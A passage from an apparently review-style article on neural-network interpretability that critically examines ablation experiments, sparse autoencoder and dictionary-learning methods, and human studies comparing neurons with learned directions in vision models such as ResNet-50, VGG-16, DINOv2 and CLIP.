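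The penalty could shift a network's selectivity from single units to mixtures of units instead of removing it. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched for the most selective mixtures and found that these had also become less selective, except in the last two convolutional layers. The highest selectivity barely changed there, so some class information in those layers may have moved from single units to mixtures.

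Ranadive and colleagues applied a much stronger penalty on selectivity to the first three modules of an ImageNet ResNet-50. The penalty impaired the network when applied from the start of training, but had little effect when it began after the first epoch. Selectivity normally rises sharply in that epoch and then falls in these modules. The researchers regard the selective units left in a trained network's early and middle layers as remnants of this phase.

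These experiments show that networks can learn to classify images with much less class selectivity, but an ordinary network may still use the selective units it has. The scene-trained AlexNet, for example, recognized far fewer youth hostels without its bed unit, even if a differently trained AlexNet might not need one.

### Claims that an experiment could refute

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos argued that researchers too often present a striking picture or a selective unit without stating what result would prove their interpretation wrong. Their example of a very weak hypothesis, one that no experiment could refute, is that feature-selective neurons are "the foundation" of a network's function. Predicting that such neurons exist is only slightly better, since they could exist without mattering to that function.

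A strong prediction about ablation names the feature, the images on which accuracy should fall and the size of the effect. If a network relies on single units that respond to curves, ablating them should lower accuracy on round objects in proportion to how selective the units are. If it relies more on mixtures of units, ablating a mixture that represents curves should do more damage than ablating single units. The curve detectors in GoogLeNet would suit this experiment, because researchers know their tuning in detail and Gorton has found mixtures to compare them with.

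*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that causal methods now come closer to this standard but still lack stable units to intervene on, predictable effects and clear criteria for success. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points to reforms in psychology, including registering predictions in advance and correcting for multiple comparisons. Both would help with class-by-class ablation, because a researcher who searches the results for 1,000 classes will nearly always find one that seems to fit the label.

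### When other units can take over

A network may use a unit even if removing it has no visible effect. Suppose a photograph of a tabby gets a score of 12 for "tabby" and 9 for the runner-up, and three similar units each contribute 2 points to the tabby score. Removing any one of them leaves 10, so the network still gives the right answer, but removing two leaves 8, which is too low. All three units would therefore seem useless if tested one at a time. Recording the class score instead of the accuracy would reveal each unit's contribution here, but not if another unit became more active to compensate. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) studies this kind of compensation in the language model GPT-2 small by measuring a component's importance after others have been removed.

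Removing groups of units is a partial remedy. Zhou and colleagues built each group in AlexNet by repeatedly adding the unit whose removal most lowered accuracy on a scene class. Removing five units lowered accuracy on the class by 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random groups had almost no effect.

Recent work on vision transformers also favours groups of units over single ones. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) traces sets of connected units that represent a concept. Ablating these sets in transformers lowered accuracy by 33.85 points, compared with 0.81 for equally many random units. Random units are an easy comparison, however, because many may hardly respond to the images in question. Equally active units from outside the set would be a harder comparison. *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers* (2025) searches ImageNet-trained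 ViTs for a path of influential neurons through the layers, then tests it by intervening on the path and by pruning other neurons. Comparable class-by-class results for single units in ConvNeXt seem to be missing, so it is unclear whether its units are more or less specialized than AlexNet's.

Redundancy can differ greatly even between parts of one system. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) reports that disrupting perception in InstructBLIP, a model that answers questions about images, required removing 8% to 26% of the neurons in its image network. In the small module that passes the result to the language model, removing 0.33% to 1.63% was enough. Switching off single units could therefore have different effects in two architectures because one has more spare units, rather than because the labels fit one better than the other.

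Retraining a network after an ablation tests whether it can learn to replace what it lost. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) ablated ResNets in bands according to the size of their weights. On CIFAR-10, removing the top tenth reduced accuracy to about chance, and retraining didn't restore it. The networks recovered after the removal of any other tenth. However, a network that recovers may still have been using the removed part before the ablation.

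### What to put in a unit's place

Whether zero is a neutral value for a switched-off unit depends on the unit. Suppose a unit gives 10 for the 2% of photographs that show dogs and 0 for the rest. Setting it to zero gives the next layer the value it normally receives for photographs without dogs, while setting it to its mean of 0.2 gives a value the unit never produces. A channel in a transformer's running sum might instead vary between 8 and 12. Setting that channel to zero would give the next layer a value outside the channel's normal range, while setting it to its mean of 10 would remove only the variation.

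Morcos and colleagues compared setting units to zero with setting them to their mean activation on CIFAR-10. The mean did more damage, so they used zero throughout. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) recommends the mean, or a value taken from another input, because zero is arbitrary and can push a model far outside its usual range. That work concerns language models, so it doesn't necessarily conflict with the CIFAR-10 finding. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) proposes a constant chosen by optimization.

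The choice of replacement value can change which components appear important. In the GPT-2 experiments of *Conditional Co-Ablation*, a ranking based on single ablations scored 0.60 with zeros, 0.69 with values from other inputs and 0.75 with means. For image classifiers, a drop in a class's accuracy is much better evidence that the class depends on the unit if it occurs with all of these replacements than if it occurs only with zeros. With zeros, the later layers may be failing because their input is unusual rather than because it lacks the unit's information.

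Even setting a unit to a typical value can create an unusual combination of activations, such as an active "bedroom" pattern with no sign of a bed. Changing the photograph instead of the unit partly avoids this, because every activation then comes from an actual image. Bau and colleagues made adversarial changes to about 1,000 scene photographs so that the network would misclassify them. The units whose activations changed most were those that ablation had identified as important to the original class or the false one. When a ski resort was misclassified as a bedroom, the units for snow, mountains, houses and trees became less active, and the units for beds, heads and sofas became more active. Adversarial images are also unusual, but the agreement between the two methods makes it less likely that the ablation results come only from setting activations to zero.

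## Replacing neurons with learned directions

When people mispredict a neuron's responses or a label fails to match them, the problem may be the explanation or the choice to explain a single neuron. If a network spreads its features over many neurons, even a perfect explanation of one neuron will read like a list of unrelated things. The rotation test on AlexNet showed that neurons match human concepts better than random mixtures of neurons do, but it did not show whether particular mixtures would match them better still. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that, in an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, explanations based on principal components, the mixtures of neurons that capture the most variation in activations, were more complete and easier to understand than explanations based on neurons.

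### Learning a dictionary

Dictionary learning rewrites a layer's activations as weighted sums of directions from a learned list, the dictionary. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, give one objective that covers most methods:

minimize ‖A − ZDᵀ‖²

Each row of A holds the layer's activations for one image or image patch, D holds the directions, and Z gives the amount of each direction in each row. The methods place different restrictions on Z and D. K-means uses only one direction per row. Principal component analysis requires the directions to be at right angles to each other. Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) allows no negative numbers in Z or D. A sparse autoencoder computes Z with a small network and uses only a few directions per row.

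The TopK autoencoder is a common version. For an activation vector x, it computes

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

The first line subtracts a learned offset b from x and measures how strongly the result points along each direction. TopK keeps the K largest values and sets the others to zero. The second line adds up the remaining directions, each scaled by its value. Training adjusts W_enc, W_dec and b to reduce the squared difference between x and x̂. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) describes another version that has no fixed K and instead penalizes the total size of the entries in z.

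In the earlier example of three colours and two neurons, the rule with K = 1 still recovers any pure colour exactly, but it can lose a colour from a mixture. An image with red at full strength and green at half strength gives the activations (0.75, 0.43), which measure 0.75, 0 and −0.75 along the arrows for red, green and blue. The rule therefore keeps red at 0.75 and drops green.

The objective rewards accurate reconstruction from few directions, not whether people can interpret those directions. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that a dictionary can be large, sparse and nearly free of overlap without its directions matching anything a person would recognize. The method also doesn't settle what the hypothetical dog-and-carpet unit detects. Dogs and carpets may get separate directions if they excite different sets of other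 units, but one direction could cover both if the unit responds to a shaggy texture.

### Neurons against directions in two convolutional networks

*Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) used the same method to explain neurons and learned directions. In a forced-choice test, one group saw photographs chosen for neurons and another saw photographs chosen for directions. The test used 80 neurons from each of two networks, a ResNet-50 and a VGG-16.

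The researchers used non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) instead of a sparse autoencoder, partly because activations after ReLU are never negative and partly because NMF gives more stable results. To match each neuron with a direction, they took the 300 photographs that activated it most and learned ten directions from the whole layer's activations on those photographs. They chose the direction that was most often the strongest of the ten. They then re-ranked 2,900 photographs, the neuron's top 2,500 and bottom 400, by how strongly each activated that direction.

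The first experiment used the standard test on ResNet-50. Where possible, the second used weakly activating photographs that showed the same kinds of subject as the strongly activating ones, which made elimination harder. The third repeated this on VGG-16. The researchers recruited 481 people, 392 of whom completed the experiments successfully.

| Experiment | Neurons | Directions |
|---|---|---|
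| I: ResNet-50, standard test | 78.8 ± 1.5% | 83.5 ± 1.4% |
| II: ResNet-50, matched subjects | 76.2 ± 1.6% | 85.1 ± 1.4% |
| III: VGG-16, matched subjects | 77.1 ± 1.6% | 81.5 ± 1.5% |

Directions did better than neurons every time. The simple guessing model used for the GoogLeNet scores implies that people in the second experiment knew the answer in 52% of trials with neurons and 70% with directions. The gap grew when Colin and colleagues matched the subjects of the images, so elimination is unlikely to explain it, although they concede that the matching worked only partly.

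Some of the unreliability therefore comes from explaining neurons rather than directions. But the comparison favors directions in one respect, because when a neuron responds to several things, the chosen direction will tend to follow the most common one, and a single theme is easier to recognize than a mixture. Explaining the whole neuron would require the other directions too. The test still leaves out moderate activations.

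The easier directions had about the same influence on the network's output as neurons in ResNet-50, and slightly more in VGG-16. Colin and colleagues estimated influence by multiplying the activation of each neuron or direction by the gradient of the class score. The advantage of directions also increased with depth, because their scores rose in later layers (correlations of 0.35 and 0.38 in the two networks) while scores for neurons showed no significant trend after correction for multiple tests.

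### Does the neuron basis hide differences between networks?

ResNet-50 and VGG-16 scored about the same with neurons, but ResNet-50 led by 3.6 points with directions. Colin and colleagues conclude that comparisons based on neurons can hide real differences between architectures, and they propose that superposition affects ResNet-50 more.

Their evidence for this is a measure of how closely a direction d lines up with a single neuron in a layer of p neurons:

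H = (√p − ‖d‖₁/‖d‖₂) / (√p − 1)

Here ‖d‖₁ is the sum of the direction's weights and ‖d‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. H is 1 for a direction that uses one neuron and 0 for a direction that uses all neurons equally. The average H was 0.40 in ResNet-50 and 0.45 in VGG-16. In a layer of 256 neurons, a direction spread evenly over 100 of them would score 0.40, and one spread evenly over about 86 would score 0.45.

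That difference is statistically clear but small. It also measures how widely features are spread, and features can be spread without superposition, as in Shi and colleagues' rotation example.

The evidence that the networks' ranking reverses in the human scores is weaker than the evidence that directions outperform neurons. Moving from neurons to directions raised accuracy by 8.9 points on ResNet-50 and 4.4 on VGG-16. Based on the published margins, the difference between these gains is 4.5 ± 3.1 points, but those margins reflect variation between participants rather than between the 80 neurons. The reported p-value of 0.016 for ResNet-50's lead with directions also matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.03. Results from two networks can show that a ranking can depend on whether neurons or directions are used, but not how often this happens.

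### Neurons against directions in vision transformers

The most direct comparison for transformers is in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*. The researchers trained TopK autoencoders on every layer of a supervised ViT and rated 640 randomly chosen neurons and directions per layer without knowing which were which. They gave each neuron or direction a 1 if it looked interpretable, 0.5 for "maybe" and 0 for "no". Sixteen people from outside the field did the same. Both groups rated directions higher than neurons in every layer. Ratings were lowest in the middle layers, where some directions responded to vanishing points or to the space between two objects.

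These ratings show how coherent the examples looked, not whether people could predict anything from them. The researchers also selected small sets of neurons or directions and calculated how much of the class score each set preserved, averaged over sets of different sizes. In the supervised ViT, directions preserved 94% and neurons 61%, compared with 30% for random sets of directions and 25% for random sets of neurons. Directions have an advantage in this test because only a few are active on any patch, whereas most neurons in this part of a transformer are active on every patch. A fixed number of directions therefore covers more of the activity, which is also a practical reason to use them.

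A larger dictionary isn't the only cause of the improvement. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that the top images for a direction in CLIP were more similar to each other than those for a neuron, even when the autoencoder had only as many directions as the layer had neurons. The score is the average similarity between pairs of images, weighted by activation, so it resembles SemanticLens's clarity measure and has the same weaknesses.

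### Pointing and describing in six transformers

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin and colleagues found that elimination inflated scores on the forced-choice task, so they replaced it with two new tasks and used these to test directions in six transformers. ViT-S and ViT-B had learned from category labels. The other four were foundation models, which learn from very large datasets and serve as a basis for many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP learned from images with captions. The researchers trained a linear classifier on top of each model to relate it to ImageNet's categories.

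They then trained a TopK autoencoder with K = 38 on each network's final representation, using every patch of about 1.28 million ImageNet photographs. Each autoencoder learned ten times as many directions as the layer had neurons, 3,840 for ViT-S and 7,680 for the others. To choose directions for testing, they picked one photograph from each of 559 broader categories that cover ImageNet's 1,000 classes. For each photograph they took the three directions that contributed most to the classifier's prediction, leaving out any that were active on more than 10% of patches. This gave 1,677 trials per network. The number of distinct directions ranged from 545 in CLIP to 1,305 in ViT-B, because some were chosen for more than one photograph.

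Participants in both tasks saw a MACO visualization, nine strongly activating photographs and a heatmap for each photograph. The heatmaps came from RISE, which hides random parts of a photograph and records how the activation changes. In the pointing task, participants clicked where they expected the direction to be active in a new photograph. The score depends on p, the share of pixels whose heatmap value is below that of the clicked pixel, and on p_μ, the same share for the average heatmap value:

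score = 0.5 · p / p_μ, if p is below p_μ

score = 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − p_μ) / (1 − p_μ), otherwise

If 70% of pixels have below-average values, a click on a pixel that has a higher value than 91% of the others scores 0.85, and a click on one that has a higher value than 35% scores 0.25.

In the description task, participants wrote a short description and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. "Plausibility" is the similarity, measured with CLIP, between the description and small crops around the hottest point of each photograph. "Agreement" is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same direction. The task covered about 300 directions per network. The researchers collected more than 15,000 responses and analysed the roughly 13,400 that came from the 377 participants who passed their checks. The table gives medians. The pointing score, which the researchers call localizability,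 is out of 100.

| Network | Pointing | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, supervised | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B, supervised | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

The plausibility scores differ little, but chance level is 0.19, the average score descriptions would get if paired with the wrong direction. ViT-B scores 0.083 above chance and SigLIP 0.063, so the difference between them is about a quarter of ViT-B's lead over chance. People were most confident about DINOv2, even though they pointed least accurately and agreed least on that network.

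Colin and colleagues conclude that foundation models are less interpretable than supervised networks of the same size. All four foundation models scored below the supervised ViT-B on pointing, plausibility and agreement, but ViT-B is the only supervised network of that size in the study. The smaller ViT-S barely beat CLIP and DINOv3 at pointing. The study also used ImageNet for the photographs, the classifier and the choice of directions, and ImageNet suits networks trained to name categories. A direction in DINOv2 that helps to judge depth, for example, might be easier to understand from pictures chosen to show depth.

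### Six networks are few for a correlation

The researchers next looked for network properties that might explain the scores, and locality was the best predictor. They measured it by applying the formula for H to heatmaps instead of directions, so a heatmap with all its activation on one pixel scores 1 and a uniform one scores 0. Across the six networks, locality correlated at 0.91 with pointing, 0.99 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement. This makes sense because a small hot spot shows a person exactly where to look. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* likewise warns that top images may fail to explain a direction whose activity isn't confined to one place.

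The scores did not correlate significantly with performance on other tasks. For pointing, the correlation was −0.48 with ImageNet accuracy, −0.54 with the ability to outline objects and 0.12 with the ability to tell which patches belong to the same object. Colin and colleagues therefore describe interpretability as independent of capability.

Six networks are too few to support that conclusion. The observed correlation of −0.48 is compatible with true values from about −0.93 to 0.54, so there could be a strong trade-off, no relationship or a moderate benefit. The correlation between plausibility and outlining objects was −0.77, which would be large if real, but it wasn't significant (p = 0.07).

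The positive findings need the same caution. The correlation of 0.91 for locality is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.38 to 0.99. The study reports 33 correlations, seven of which have p-values below 0.05. Three of these are for locality, one is for how well the heatmaps compress, and three are for agreement with people's judgements of broad similarity, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass. After a correction for 33 tests, only the link between locality and plausibility would remain significant. The researchers also call the values Spearman correlations, but six untied values can't produce a Spearman correlation of 0.91, because the nearest possible results are 0.89 and 0.94. If these are Pearson correlations, one or two unusual networks could strongly influence them.

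Locality and the pointing score also share a source of error, because both come from RISE heatmaps. If RISE produces a noisy map for some network, its directions will look diffuse and people's clicks will score badly, even if the directions are easy to understand. Plausibility depends on the heatmaps too, since they determine the crops. But using whole photographs gave similar results. Agreement doesn't use heatmaps for scoring, and its correlation with locality is the weakest of the three (p = 0.048).

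### Heatmaps, selection and missing activity

Colin and colleagues checked the heatmaps by rescoring the same clicks with a second method, HSIC. They also measured how well each autoencoder reconstructed the activations and how many directions reappeared when they retrained it from a different random start.

| Network | Pointing with RISE | Pointing with HSIC | Variation reconstructed | Directions found again |
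|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 69.2 | 71% | 65% |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 73.8 | 72% | 80% |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 72.2 | 73% | 50% |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 72.4 | 82% | 51% |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 57.8 | 90% | 77% |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 64.9 | 80% | 84% |

ViT-B remains first, but its lead over DINOv3 shrinks from 6.4 points to 1.4, and CLIP and DINOv3 move ahead of ViT-S. SigLIP and DINOv2 score low with both methods. The more general claim about supervised networks depends noticeably on how one decides where a direction is active.

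The pointing task has no comparison group that clicked without seeing an explanation. People tend to click on a photograph's main object anyway, and many of the directions probably respond to that object, since they were among the most important for classifying the photograph. A simple main-object rule also did well in the earlier test with covered photographs. This clicking habit could raise the scores of some networks more than others, and the scoring formula doesn't correct for it. The formula also doesn't guarantee that random clicks average 0.5. They would average 0.40 when 70% of pixels lie below the mean. This slightly lowers the scores of directions with small hot spots, so it can't explain why they scored higher.

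Selecting directions by importance makes the results more relevant to the networks' decisions but less representative of their directions overall. The study tested 17% of ViT-B's directions and 7% of CLIP's. It also excluded directions that are active nearly everywhere, about 7 to 90 per network. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) found that in language models, the directions responsible for the largest share of activity are harder to interpret than others and more often duplicate one another. If the same is true of image networks, the excluded directions could matter more than their number suggests.

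The test omits whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, which for ViT-B is 28% of the variation in the activations. Colin and colleagues argue that reconstruction doesn't explain the ranking, because the autoencoders reconstruct nearly the same share for ViT-S and ViT-B, yet the two networks have different pointing scores. Across all six networks, however, the rank correlation between reconstruction and pointing is −0.77. An autoencoder that reconstructs less may be leaving out the parts that are hardest to understand, which would inflate the supervised networks' scores. Six networks are too few to establish this either, but training the autoencoders to reconstruct equal shares of the variation would test it.

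The study also doesn't show whether directions improved on neurons in these networks, because the main experiments didn't test neurons. A pilot on 80 units of DINOv2 gave an average score of 0.56, but the main text calls these units features and the appendix calls them neurons. The evidence for preferring directions still comes from the two convolutional networks and the blind ratings of ViTs. All six autoencoders used only the final representation, so the results don't cover the middle layers, where the blind ratings were lowest.

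### Different runs, different directions

Learned directions depend on the dictionary's training run, whereas the neurons of a trained network are fixed. Fel and colleagues trained each dictionary method four times on DINOv2, changing only the random seed. They matched the directions from different runs as closely as possible and averaged the cosine similarity between matched directions, which is 1 if the dictionaries are identical.

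| Method | Variation reconstructed | Stability across runs |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder with a size penalty | 84% | 0.71 |
| TopK autoencoder | 90% | 0.54 |
| Semi-NMF | 67% | 0.93 |
| Convex NMF | 55% | 0.93 |
| Relaxed archetypal autoencoder | 89% | 0.93 |

Fel and colleagues interpret 0.54 as meaning that roughly half the concepts are replaced in a new run. The older factorization methods are much more stable but reconstruct less of the activations.

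These figures seem to conflict with *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, which reports that 84% of DINOv2 directions were found again. The dictionaries differed in size, and the studies also used very different standards for a match. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* counted a direction as found again if any direction in the second run had a cosine above 0.5 with it, which allows an angle of up to 60 degrees. Fel and colleagues use a direction important for "rabbit" as an example of instability. They say it has no counterpart in another run, but its best match there had a cosine of 0.58, so it would count as found again under the looser rule.

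Their own remedy, the archetypal autoencoder in the last row, requires each direction to be a weighted average of typical activation patterns, or close to one. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, dispute that this requirement produces the stability, because the archetypal runs all started from the same dictionary while the ordinary autoencoders started from different random ones. Using DINOv2 activations for photographs of rabbits, they measured the average distance between two runs, where 0 means identical. The distance was 0.43 for ordinary TopK autoencoders with random starts, 0.24 for archetypal ones, and 0.07 for ordinary ones that shared the archetypal starting point.

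Agreement between runs that start in the same place is poor evidence that the directions exist in the network. It would be better evidence if runs with different starts converged. When Brzozowski and Chung tested this in a small language model, archetypal autoencoders converged more slowly than ordinary ones. Their image experiment covers only one class and one group of settings, so the archetypal method might still help elsewhere.

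Human tests are unlikely to show which directions are reproducible. When Colin and colleagues kept only the directions that reappeared in the second run, no network's pointing score changed by more than 3.3 points. CLIP's score fell, so people had pointed more accurately for the directions that did not reappear. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) similarly reports that directions in language models could still receive plausible explanations when other runs failed to reproduce them.

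### Tests with known objects

Learned directions can also mix several things, as neurons do. To measure this, Fel and colleagues built twelve sets of collages, each image combining four objects from a set of 9 to 20. They trained dictionaries with as many directions as objects on the activations of pretrained networks. They checked whether each object had a direction whose activation was above some threshold when the object was present and below it otherwise. TopK autoencoders averaged 82% on ResNet and 83% on ViT. Archetypal autoencoders reached 96% on both.

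The lower figures are less impressive than they look because, with four objects per image, a direction that never became active would be right 56% of the time in a set of 9 objects and 80% in a set of 20. Ordinary autoencoders therefore often failed to give each object its own direction, even in this simple setting. The archetypal ones did much better, and the dispute over their stability doesn't directly affect this result. But collages with a known number of objects are far easier than photographs, for which nobody knows how many directions a dictionary should have.

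For photographs, researchers have to rely on indirect scores. Chiaburu and colleagues compared several, including reconstruction, sparsity, overlap between directions and the similarity score from the CLIP study. They used autoencoders trained on DINOv2, a ViT and SigLIP, with photographs from ImageNet and two other collections. They also added a test in which a language model reads captions of image patches, proposes what a direction responds to and predicts its activation on other patches. A user study supported this test. The scores did not correlate with one another or with the language model's success at prediction, so a better score on one of them doesn't necessarily make an autoencoder easier to understand.

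For each direction, the prediction test uses five strongly activating photographs and five random ones. Correlation failed both of Oikarinen and colleagues' tests on this kind of mixture, so a label that is too broad could pass the prediction test, whether it describes a direction or a neuron.
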